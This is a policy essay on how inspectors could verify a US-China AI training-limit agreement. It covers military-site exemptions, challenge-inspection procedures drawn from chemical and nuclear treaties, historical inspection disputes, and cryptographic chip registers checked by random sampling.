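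The draft agreement includes only a weak version of this advice. Under Article V, the parties "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with other computers, apart from supporting equipment. Scher and colleagues cite START I as a precedent, because it barred long-range missiles from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. They concede that the separation is not strictly necessary, since many data centers mix the two kinds of hardware and reorganizing them could cost more than monitoring them. That is reasonable for a commercial hall, where an inspector can see which racks hold AI chips, but less convincing for a hall that no inspector may enter, because much of the evidence there comes from the meter.

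The US Army, by contrast, is offering companies 25-year leases on nine bases for power plants and commercial data centers, with proposals due by January 18, 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). It has also chosen developers for two other sites, Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Each project would cost about $2 billion, and the Army would receive computing power in return for its land. The Army's long-term aim is to combine commercial computing, sensitive military data processing and power generation on one campus, according to *以土地换算力* ("land for computing power"), an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Chinese inspectors checking the commercial chips would then have to enter an American base.

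The companies have not yet built anything on the nine newly offered bases, so negotiators have an opportunity to arrange inspections during construction. Baker and colleagues describe an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a facility with its declared design, partly through visits during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. At an AI site, inspectors could examine the walls, power supply and cable ducts of a future defense hall while it was still empty. They would not see any military work and could later concentrate on the hall's boundary, though they would still need to know about any rebuilding.

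Separation also creates a military risk, because listing a dedicated military AI site in a declared register identifies it as a target. Moving the defense hall out of the example site might make the commercial halls safer in a war, but it would make the military chips easier to single out.

### Exemption, lighter checks or equal treatment

Negotiators also have to decide whether inspectors get any evidence from military sites. The Additional Protocol that the United States signed with the IAEA in 1998 expanded the agency's access to information and sites, but it includes a broad national security exclusion. The United States can refuse to apply the protocol wherever it would give the agency access to activities of "direct national security significance". The United States alone decides what qualifies, according to the government's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

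American law makes the exclusion mandatory for many sites. The U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* forbids the government to declare to the IAEA, or let it inspect, any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Another provision covers evidence collected at a distance, allowing the IAEA to sample the environment over a wide area only if this gives it no access to anything of such significance. An equally broad exemption for the defense hall would have to cover the site's main power meter, because inspectors could use it to estimate the number of chips in the hall.

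This is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA knows and accepts that some American nuclear material is undeclared. American governments volunteered for inspections largely to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that safeguards would not put their industries at a disadvantage, and the inspections were never meant to catch the United States breaking a limit. An American weapons plant excluded from inspection therefore violates nothing, but a limit on AI training would apply to both sides' military chips. An exemption would let the host run the 8,000 chips in the defense hall without anyone checking. In one year at half speed, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly three times what training Meta's largest Llama 3 model required.

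There is still a serious case for exemption, because it requires no new technology, leaks the least information, and might be accepted by a military that would otherwise block the agreement. A higher limit would also make it less dangerous, since the hall would need more than nine months for a forbidden run with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and about eight years with 10<sup>27</sup>. Improvements in algorithms would erode that margin.

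The exemption could also be much narrower. At mobile-missile bases, START I exempted the buildings where the parties stored reentry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, but not the whole base. For missiles based on trains, the site diagrams had to include every associated structure large enough to hold an item subject to inspection. An AI agreement could set a similar threshold for electricity supply. About 63 chips running at half speed would take a year to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and would draw roughly 90 kilowatts. A military room with a smaller supply could stay closed to inspectors, though the agreement would also have to limit the number of such rooms, because a host might link several for one run. This exemption might cover the servers in a command post, but it would not cover the defense hall.

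Scher and colleagues prefer lighter checks, and Article VII(5) of their draft varies the methods by how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when inspectors do enter. One reason is that armies and intelligence agencies may own computers that are powerful enough to fall under the agreement but aren't used for AI. The inspecting party would still need evidence that these computers were not doing forbidden work.

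Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site at first because automated monitoring is not yet good enough. Article VII(5) would reduce the inspectors' presence at military sites, where a host has the most to hide and controls the building completely. Another part of the same article requires the host to switch the chips off if the available methods cannot give enough assurance. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring features on the chips could take two to five more years to develop, and few defense ministries would leave 8,000 chips idle for that long.

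Equal treatment would hold military sites to the same standard of proof as commercial ones. The chemical weapons inspection rules come close to this. The OPCW must protect confidential information about both civil and military sites. A host may mark equipment, documents or areas as sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, but must still demonstrate compliance. With equal treatment, a host would gain nothing by calling a commercial hall military. But foreign inspectors would come closer to military secrets, which might lead some states to refuse to join.

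Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if states see them as unfair. The nuclear system already has this problem. The United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, has the right to manage inspectors' access to protect national security activities, a right that states without nuclear weapons do not have. The United States made this inequality easier to tolerate by accepting inspections of its civil sites, and 61 states had signed additional protocols by the end of March 2002. Lighter checks on military AI sites would mainly benefit states with large military clusters, while a small state with only commercial data centers would face full inspections.

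Companies could object too. If one military hall qualifies a whole site for lighter checks, its owner's trade secrets are safer than those of a competitor without defense work, and the competitor may seek a defense contract. Industry opposition can be powerful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a protocol for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they worried about trade secrets. It recommends focusing AI inspections on the largest clusters. Sorting sites by size seems fairer than sorting them by owner, since military and commercial clusters of equal size would have to provide the same evidence.

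The most defensible arrangement is probably to require the same proof at every site but let the host choose among agreed methods. The owners of the defense hall could accept machines that check its power use and traffic, install links too slow for large-scale training, keep fewer chips there or admit inspectors. The host would then bear the burden created by its own secrecy. But for a large military cluster that needs fast links, the arrangement depends on monitoring equipment that both sides trust, which does not yet exist.

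### How sorting can fail

The simplest failure is to classify too much. Officials tend to choose the stricter category because they gain little by releasing a document and may lose their jobs if it turns out to contain a secret. Each choice may look reasonable, but if the host of the example site moves its chip register, cabling and logs from "declared" and "seen on site" to "checked by machine", inspectors have almost no other evidence to check the machines against. The OPCW's rule that confidentiality must not conceal a violation helps only if someone can challenge a classification. Negotiators could require the host to offer another form of proof for every item that it withholds and inspectors need.

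Relabeling civilian halls as military is more dangerous. Under the 1977 safeguards agreement between the United States and the IAEA, reproduced by FAS, the United States can add or remove facilities from the list open to inspection "as it deems appropriate". That freedom matters little when inspections are voluntary, but under a training limit that exempts military halls from inspection, it would let a host escape inspection by signing a contract. If the government rented the 32,000 chips that do research at the example site, the exempt area would grow to 40,000 chips, which could complete a forbidden training run in about 14 hours. The government might also have a legitimate reason to rent them, such as a crisis, and inspectors kept out of the exempt area could not tell whether it did.

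The draft lets the technical body choose the checks, so most states could not relabel a hall by themselves. But the United States and China could each veto heavier checks or block a challenge inspection at their own sites. The host also would not have to report a change of customer, because no chips would move. Negotiators could close some of these gaps by fixing the list of military halls when the agreement starts, capping the number of chips in them, and requiring a last full inspection before any hall is added to the list.

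Classifications can also become outdated. The draft counts hardware as an AI chip if someone can effectively repurpose it for AI, even if its maker intended another use, and Scher and colleagues admit that there is no sharp line between AI chips and others. New software could therefore bring a military weather-forecasting computer under the agreement. Sites that are too small to matter now may also become important later. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together.

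The draft lets the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This procedure does not cover the rules for sensitive sites, so an outdated arrangement for a defense hall could last until both council members were willing to replace it.

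Information can also become more or less sensitive over time. Power readings became more sensitive once researchers showed that they could reveal a model's design, while a three-year-old utilization log may no longer interest anyone. The OPCW requires its classification system to provide for the "justified durability" of secrecy, so that information stays confidential only as long as there is a reason. An AI agreement could give each label an expiry date and require a yearly review of the categories. After a review, the host might release information it used to withhold, but stricter labels can't protect readings that a rival already has.

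## Running the visit: inspectors, routes and instruments

Once both sides have agreed what inspectors may learn, the host has to take them through a working data center while showing them little else. Negotiators call the rules for such visits "managed access". The host may shield secrets unrelated to the inspection but must still help the inspectors answer their question. Chemical and nuclear agreements have contained such rules since the 1990s, and much of the procedure would suit a data center. The main difference is that the computers, which a chemical plant can cover during a visit, are what AI inspectors come to see.

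### Terms of entry

Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, because the host has not chosen the time and may not want the visit. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, any party with credible information about dangerous AI activity can request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council must approve the request by consensus. The host then has to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Both the host and the requesting party must have approved the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Inspectors may give the council only information relevant to the agreement.

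Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the convention's rules. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The Congressional Research Service lists the protocol's notice periods in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

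| | Draft AI agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China must both agree | Any member can demand an inspection; three quarters of the council can stop it within 12 hours | The agency requests access |
| Timing | Access within 24 hours of the council's call | At least 12 hours' notice before the team lands; access up to 108 hours after landing | At least 24 hours' notice for undeclared places; at least two hours for some visits to declared facilities |
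| Inspectors | People whom the host and the requesting party have approved | OPCW inspectors, with no nationals of either state; the requesting state may send an observer | Agency staff whom the state has accepted |
| Limit | 20 a year per party | 84 hours per visit, unless the host agrees to more | No mechanical or systematic checking of declarations |

The nuclear protocol requires the agency to give the host at least 24 hours' warning, whereas the 24 hours in the draft protects inspectors, because it is the longest a host may keep them waiting. Hosts of chemical inspections can take far longer, partly because they may dispute the site's perimeter, and at an undeclared site five days may pass between notice and entry. Chemical inspectors can take wipes and soil samples, which may show traces even after a hurried clean-up. But a data center operator can erase logs in minutes, so even the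 draft's 24 hours is too long to save digital evidence. It is short enough to preserve hardware evidence, since a host would struggle to truck thousands of chips past a watched gate in a day.

The rule about pertinent findings protects a secret only if the inspectors never write it down, because the draft does not provide for the host to read the findings before they leave, and the technical body may not filter them afterwards. Hosts of chemical inspections have more protection. They see a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can identify unrelated confidential information that they want kept inside the OPCW, though the OPCW makes the final decision.

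For the inspecting party, the American and Chinese vetoes are a bigger problem. Even under the chemical weapons rules, which make challenge inspections very difficult to block, no state had requested one by 2021. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to request such inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

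Their article came out of a research event in April 2026 that used the arms-control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. At the same event, Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, followed by automatic triggers and coverage of a weapon's whole life cycle. START I scored 59, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles 54, and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the scores measure what a treaty allows rather than whether it worked. Scher and colleagues' draft would probably score well on depth of access but poorly on automatic triggers.

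### Choosing the inspectors

Under the draft, the technical body would keep lists of inspectors acceptable to both sides. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification* describes a similar process at the OPCW. The OPCW sends each state the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors, and the state has 30 days to refuse anyone in writing. It can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host cannot remove anyone from that team. Without this rule, a host could delay an inspection by rejecting the team's most capable inspectors when they arrived.

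Negotiators must also decide who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the states inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. A government that sends its own people gets findings it trusts, but its team is more likely to include intelligence officers. Institutional staff are a smaller risk to the host if they really work for the institution, and the host would find it harder to dismiss their findings as politically motivated.

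Some companies and armies may not want any foreigner near their chips, even if both sides have carefully vetted the team. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that states accepted inspectors and their equipment close to nuclear secrets. The superpowers also inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before extending inspections to the more sensitive long-range ones. AI inspectors could likewise start in commercial data halls.

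### Sealing the site

Inspectors first have to stop the host from removing evidence. In the 1990s, Iraqi officials moved banned items out of the back door of a facility while UN inspectors came in at the front, according to satellite intelligence cited in the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must start recording every departing vehicle within 12 hours of the team arriving in the country. Inspectors then watch the exits themselves and may look inside vehicles, although the host can shield unrelated cargo.

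Chemical weapons inspectors may not search people or private cars. This limit matters little for drums of chemicals, but a drive containing a model's weights fits in a pocket. Scher and colleagues would let officials inspect people as well as vehicles during the 24 hours before entry, which would give foreign officials a reason to handle engineers' phones and bags. As a compromise, the host's guards could do the searching while an inspector watches. Searches at the gate can't stop data from leaving by cable, so network taps are needed for that.

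Before the inspectors go in, the host briefs them for up to three hours. It gives them a scale map of the site and points out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan naming the areas they want to see. At an AI site, the map could stay in the briefing room.

Surprise is valuable too, and hosts will try to prevent it. Iraqi agents bugged inspectors' hotel rooms and offices to learn where they were going next. If inspectors wait until they arrive to draw lots for which rooms to visit, the host can't learn the choice in advance by eavesdropping.

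### Escorts, routes and covers

The host may accompany chemical inspectors everywhere and observe every check, as long as this does not delay them. Inspectors may not operate anything at the plant themselves and must ask an employee to do it. In a data center, an engineer would type the commands while the inspector watched the screen. A host representative sits in on interviews and can object to irrelevant questions. If the head of the inspection team insists on a question, it goes to the host in writing. The host's presence makes it much harder for inspectors to recruit staff as spies. But an employee is unlikely to report a violation in front of the employer, so inspectors still need the separate whistleblower channel.

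If inspectors go wherever they like, the host can hide little, whether forbidden work or legitimate secrets. A fixed route exposes the least, but a dishonest host will keep forbidden work away from it. The chemical weapons rules include a compromise called random selective access, in which the two sides agree on a number or percentage of buildings and the inspectors pick which ones. Inspectors can sample the contents of a sensitive building in the same way. The host cannot predict what they will choose, and they see only a fraction of the site.

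Along the route, the host of a chemical weapons inspection may remove papers, cover displays and equipment, log computers off and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. The host of an AI inspection would have to be more selective, because inspectors would need to see the chips and, in some halls, the cables. It could still hide customers' names, control-room screens and suppliers' labels. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids deliberate concealment from satellites, so a tarpaulin over the rooftop cooling units might violate it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found seven such bans, all in past bilateral treaties.

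Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that covers an object must make every reasonable effort to show that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation. It can, for instance, lift part of the cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The American version of the nuclear protocol gives the host more discretion. According to NTI (2021), the United States decides when and where to manage inspectors' access. The State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* adds that the affected department makes such decisions alone when it needs to protect national security information. Under that rule, a defense ministry alone would decide how much access inspectors get to its own data hall, so the chemical rule is the better model for a limit that binds both sides.

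### How US intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Many of its experts were on loan from governments. In May 1993 it began using cameras to watch distant sites, eventually covering more than 300. The cameras recorded onto magnetic tape, which inspectors periodically drove out to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM started sending the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays instead.

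The relays had a second purpose, according to *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999), a Washington Post article based on accounts from US government employees and documents. The American technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and had placed some stations near important military communications sites. Microwave beams are narrow and hard to pick up from aircraft or satellites, so the United States could not easily have intercepted the messages another way. Most of the messages were unrelated to banned weapons. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy head about the operation, but not Rolf Ekeus or Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM one after the other. American officials had considered the danger of discrediting arms inspections but thought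 discovery unlikely.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about another operation, in which inspectors carried radio scanners around Iraq in backpacks to find out how the country was hiding its weapons programs. Time reported that the scanners came from Israel's intelligence agency, and that by the end of 1997 UNSCOM's leaders feared an Iraqi search would expose the scanners. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that the eavesdropping continued intermittently for nearly three years. It served the inspections, but it also gave Washington information about Saddam Hussein's inner circle, because the Iraqis hiding the weapons programs belonged to it.

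Some of the information helped to select bombing targets. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, says that CIA agents on early teams used GPS to record the exact positions of military factories, and that American cruise missiles hit those sites soon afterwards. The Intercept (2015) reports his account and adds that the US Air Force confirmed using UNSCOM's data to choose targets for a bombing campaign in December 1998. Iraq then barred the inspectors and was still keeping them out in March 1999.

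The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than the evidence for the scanners, which the US government acknowledged. Officials refused to comment on the antennas, and Ekeus doubted that they existed. He said the relay stations stood in the open and that Iraqi technicians were dismantling them all the time. If Gellman's sources are right, Iraq missed the antennas despite having ample opportunity to examine the equipment. An extra antenna may be easy to overlook in a structure built to hold antennas, especially without a drawing that shows what should be there.

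A ban on transmitters would have prevented the interception through the relays. UNSCOM had worked without transmitters until March 1996, although it saw its pictures late. Institutions would be reluctant to give up live monitoring, because they use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If an AI agreement needs transmitters, the host could build them from agreed drawings while the inspectors check the work. Neither a ban nor host-built transmitters would have stopped an inspector from noting a factory's position.

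Another remedy, recommended by a UN panel in March 1999, was for UNSCOM to use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). This would be expensive for an AI inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that cannot match developers' salaries will be tempted to borrow people from governments or from the host's competitors.

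### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed 30 American inspectors to live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still produced permitted missiles, and the Americans had to make sure no banned SS-20 left with them. They planned to use an X-ray system called CargoScan to examine the missiles inside their railcars. According to an official American history hosted by FAS, Soviet officials had to accept the technical documents before the equipment was shipped, then the equipment and the operating procedures before anyone could scan a missile.

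In December 1989, the two governments signed a memorandum authorizing the equipment and procedures, but they still disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready. In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the memorandum already gave him the right to use the system.

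On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory. American inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound, where it stayed under constant observation for eight days. On the evening of March 9, the Soviets announced that they were taking it away and that more railcars would follow without scans. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He ordered photographs and asked the Soviets to open the missile's canister, as the treaty provided, and they did. Two more missiles left the same day after only a manual inspection, according to the next part of the history on FAS.

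Secretary of State James Baker officially protested. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making CargoScan less effective. The system was working by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) calls the missile's departure a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

Since the experts needed only five days, the governments could probably have avoided the crisis by requiring a joint acceptance test before the first missile arrived. The test would have covered the machine's measurements, what it stored and who kept the tapes. The governments also needed a substitute check that applied automatically to every missile until CargoScan passed. Opening the canister was the substitute for the first missile, but the other two left without it. A similar dispute over stored data could easily arise with a power meter, because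 the meter stores readings for every second while the inspecting party may need only a monthly total.

### Trusting an instrument

A host fears that the inspectors' meter contains a hidden recorder or transmitter, and inspectors fear that the host's meter is rigged to show whatever readings the host wants.

The OPCW keeps its own instruments, calibrates them and protects them against alteration. The host can examine them at the airport and exclude any that do not match the approved type or lack the right documents. This check catches a substituted instrument but may miss a well-hidden component. If the host supplies the instrument, no foreign device comes near its secrets, and inspectors can test a power meter by connecting it to a heater whose consumption they know. But a rigged meter could pass that test and give false readings later. The two sides can also examine the instrument together,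 which is slower but gives both a chance to object before the visit. The Soviet approvals for CargoScan came closer to this approach.

Taking an instrument apart is the most thorough way to check it, but neither side wants to use one that the other has just reassembled. After a visit, the instrument may also contain secret readings, so the host won't let the inspectors take it home to examine. Random selection avoids both problems. The inspectors bring several identical copies, and the host picks one at random for the visit and takes the others apart. If the host supplies the copies, the roles are reversed.

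Suppose the inspectors bring ten meters and have rigged one. The host picks one at random for the visit and dismantles the other nine, so it has a one in ten chance of using the rigged meter. Otherwise, it dismantles the rigged meter and catches the inspectors. If they rig two or more, the host always dismantles at least one. The host should not save effort by dismantling only one of the nine, because the inspectors' best strategy would then be to rig five, which would get a rigged meter into the building undetected about 28 percent of the time.

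These odds hold only if the host can recognize a rigged part. It may not notice a change inside a microchip, and comparing the ten copies won't reveal a hidden flaw if they all share it. Simple instruments with published designs are therefore worth some loss of accuracy. After the visit, the meter should stay at the site or be destroyed while both sides watch.

### Notes, exit checks and hidden devices

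Chemical inspectors normally ask the host to take photographs for them, then check that the pictures show what they asked for. Each side keeps a copy. Within 24 hours after a visit ends, the team gives the host a document containing its preliminary findings and a list of all the samples, copied documents and other material it is taking away. The team leader signs the document and the host countersigns it.

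Chemical weapons inspectors have the same personal inviolability as diplomats. The host may not read or seize their papers, and they may send coded messages to headquarters throughout the visit. These privileges protect inspectors from intimidation, but would also let a spy carry out a notebook of network diagrams. For AI inspections, the two sides could agree on narrower privileges. Inspectors would leave phones and watches at the gate, write only in numbered notebooks supplied for the visit, and let the host read the notebooks before they leave. Because the host might try to remove evidence of a violation, disputed pages could stay on site in a container sealed by both sides until the two governments settle the matter.

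After the visit, the host would sweep every room the inspectors entered for hidden devices. This can be hard. Gellman reports that some of UNSCOM's technical staff detected short bursts of radio from the ground when American U-2 spy planes flew over, but could not find the source. A sweep that only detects transmissions will miss a device that stays silent for days. A short route leaves less to search, and the host can also improve its chances by counting every item in and out, comparing photographs of the route taken before and after the visit, and repeating the sweep later.

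### At the door of the defense hall

Suppose a rival suspects that the owners of the example site have secretly connected the 8,000 chips in the defense hall to the 32,000 research chips, so that all 40,000 can train one model. The Executive Council calls a challenge inspection at noon on Monday. The rival's officials start watching the gates. Inside, the host switches off the control-room screens that face the corridor, clears the loading dock and covers the customers' names.

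Six inspectors from the approved list arrive at noon on Tuesday. They hand in their phones, receive notebooks and study the site map with their escorts. They have brought ten power meters, and the host picks one at random for them to use. A taped line on the floor leads to the research halls without passing the control room. There the inspectors pick cable trays at random, and an engineer opens them. They find no unexplained cables and follow the line to the defense hall.

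The host has agreed to show the inspectors the hall's outer walls, doors and cable entries. The map shows six openings for power, cooling and data, but the inspectors count seven. The seventh is a capped pipe. The host could refuse to open it, but would then have to prove some other way that no cable runs through it. The host removes the cap and lets one inspector look inside with a lamp, and the pipe is empty. The hall's outgoing data line runs through one of the six declared openings. The inspectors can't tell how much traffic the cable carries by looking at it, so agreed equipment has to check that.

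The inspectors then attach their meter to the hall's separate power supply. It reads 11.2 megawatts, about what 8,000 chips should draw. This supports the declared number but doesn't show how the chips work together. If the host has promised to use only slow links inside the hall, the inspectors may ask for evidence of that.

Letting one inspector in to examine a few rows chosen by lot, with unrelated labels covered, would be more useful than having inspectors look in from the doorway with the racks behind curtains. From the doorway they would see the size of the room and perhaps its cooling system, but not the links. If the hall has 50 rows of 160 chips and the host has fitted fast links in 40 of them, checking two rows would reveal the violation 96 percent of the time. If the host has changed only ten rows, checking two would reveal it 36 percent of the time, and checking five would reveal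 it 69 percent of the time. Two rows are therefore not enough, because the 1,600 chips in those ten rows, running at half speed, could complete a forbidden run in about two weeks, or in about one week with the faster, less precise arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume.

A defense ministry may reject even this. The inspectors cannot force their way in, but they can report the refusal and what the host offered instead. If no other check were possible, the host would have to switch off the hall's chips.

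Before the inspectors leave, the host reads their notebooks and strikes out a sketch of the guard posts because it is unrelated to the links. Both sides sign the list of photographs and findings. The meter stays at the site. The host's technicians sweep the taped route, the briefing room and the outside of the defense hall that evening and again a week later.

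## Counting and locating chips without exposing their use

The meter on the defense hall shows roughly how many chips are running inside, but not whether they are the ones the host declared. To check that, inspectors need a list to compare with the chips in the racks, but a complete list of a country's AI chips would be valuable to a rival. Cryptography lets the host commit to every entry on the list while keeping most of them hidden.

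### What a rival could learn from the register

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes a quarterly register that would give both the United States and China the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of a state's chips. Article V(5) also requires the state to list the interconnects between the chips.

A rival choosing targets would find the register most useful for the small sites that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find data centers with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A rival with a manufacturer's sales records could also use the serial numbers to trace when a state bought its chips and through which dealers. By comparing successive updates, it could see where the state was expanding and how quickly.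 The draft counts a broken chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, so the certificates would also show how fast a state's chips wear out.

### Committing to a list without showing it

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, typically of 256 bits. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash or find two different sets of data with the same hash. A host could hand over only the hash of its register. If it later showed the register, the inspecting party could confirm that it had not changed. Serial numbers follow patterns, so a rival might guess an entry, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

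If a single hash covered the whole register, the host would have to reveal every entry to prove any one of them. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, avoid this with a Merkle tree. For the example site, the host would hash each of the 100,000 entries, hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until, after 17 rounds, only one hash was left. The inspecting party would receive this top hash. To open one entry, the host would show the entry, its random number and 17 other hashes, which are enough to recompute the top hash without revealing the other 99,999 entries.

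Philippe and colleagues designed their system for North Korea. The United States wanted the country to declare all its nuclear sites, but North Korea could regard such a declaration as a list of targets for a preventive attack. The system divides a map of the country into about 151,000 points, roughly a mile apart. North Korea would commit to an entry for every point, stating what, if anything, was there, and would then reveal the entries one by one as negotiations advanced. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would reveal that entry. An entry marked empty would lead to a special inspection, so leaving a site out would be risky.

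The idea of hashed declarations goes back at least to a 2005 report by the US National Academies. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends it to individual warheads. Each warhead gets a "passport", a chain of hashed entries, each tied to the one before, so that a state cannot rewrite the warhead's history. With each update, the state also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the entry obeys the treaty's rules without revealing its content. Russia and the United States may distrust each other's hash functions, so the system combines one from each country and remains secure if either function is secure. An agreement with China could do the same with SM3, the Chinese standard. A team including Perry and Zhukov demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

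For chips, such a proof could show that every chip removed from one declared site had been entered at another. But it would cover only the register's entries, and a host could commit to a false register just as easily. Perry and Zhukov argue that states have strong reasons to keep accurate warhead databases, because keeping a second, false set of records could cause them to lose track of a weapon. Losing a few chips would be much less dangerous, so that argument is weaker for chips, and inspectors would still have to look at the hardware.

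Hashing also cannot hide a site where inspectors or their instruments have to stay. Scher and colleagues want continuing access to chips at first, so their agreement would still require the chips' locations. The example site's location is public, but a hashed register would still protect its chip models, serial numbers and interconnects, especially those in the defense hall. The draft calls for an unhashed register, so negotiators would have to amend Article V.

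### How many chips to check

The host must commit to the register before the inspecting party chooses which entries to open. Otherwise, the host could write the register to fit the choice. As with the choice of rooms, the inspectors should draw the entries only after they arrive, so that the host has no time to bring missing chips back.

Suppose the host of the example site has declared 100,000 chips but secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Each randomly chosen register entry has a 99 percent chance of matching a chip that is still there. If inspectors open 300 entries, or 0.3 percent of the register, the chance that all of them match is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

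The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of missing chips. Its last column shows how long the missing chips, running at half speed, would take to reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| Missing chips | Chance that a check of 300 finds a gap | Entries needed for a 95 percent chance | Time to complete a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Nearly 100 percent | About 60 | Less than 5 days |
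| 1,000 | 95 percent | About 300 | About 3 weeks |
| 100 | 26 percent | About 2,950 | About 7½ months |
| 16 | 5 percent | About 17,000 | About 4 years |

Sampling is therefore good at finding the thefts that matter most. A host that took only 100 chips would probably pass one check of 300, but the run would take so long that inspectors could repeat the check. Two quarterly visits would raise the chance of discovery to 45 percent. Baker set a similar aim when he adapted nuclear accounting to chips in 2023. He proposed that inspectors verify that there are "not many" advanced chips at undeclared locations, rather than none.

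The required sample size depends on the share of chips that are missing, and hardly at all on the size of the site. If all 1,000 missing chips had come from the defense hall, checking 23 of its 8,000 entries would give a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. The host might not have to admit anyone to the hall. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that the US government ask foreign owners to send in chips, chosen at random by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. The host could similarly carry the 23 chips to a room at the gate, but within a few hours, so that it had no time to fetch missing ones from another building.

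The opened entries leak some information too. If each one named a chip's model and its links, the inspecting party could use 300 random entries to estimate each model's share to within about six percentage points. Philippe and colleagues deal with a similar problem by nesting commitments. An outer layer contains the facts needed first and the hash of an inner layer that the state can open later. In a chip register, the outer layer might contain only the serial number and position, with the model and links in the inner layer. This would help less if the inspecting party could look up the model from the serial number.

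Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the example site would replace 450 chips a year, or roughly 110 between quarterly updates. If an honest host threw them away, more than a quarter of 300-chip checks would still find a chip missing. The draft's rule on broken chips solves this by requiring the host to keep them, so it can show them to the inspectors.

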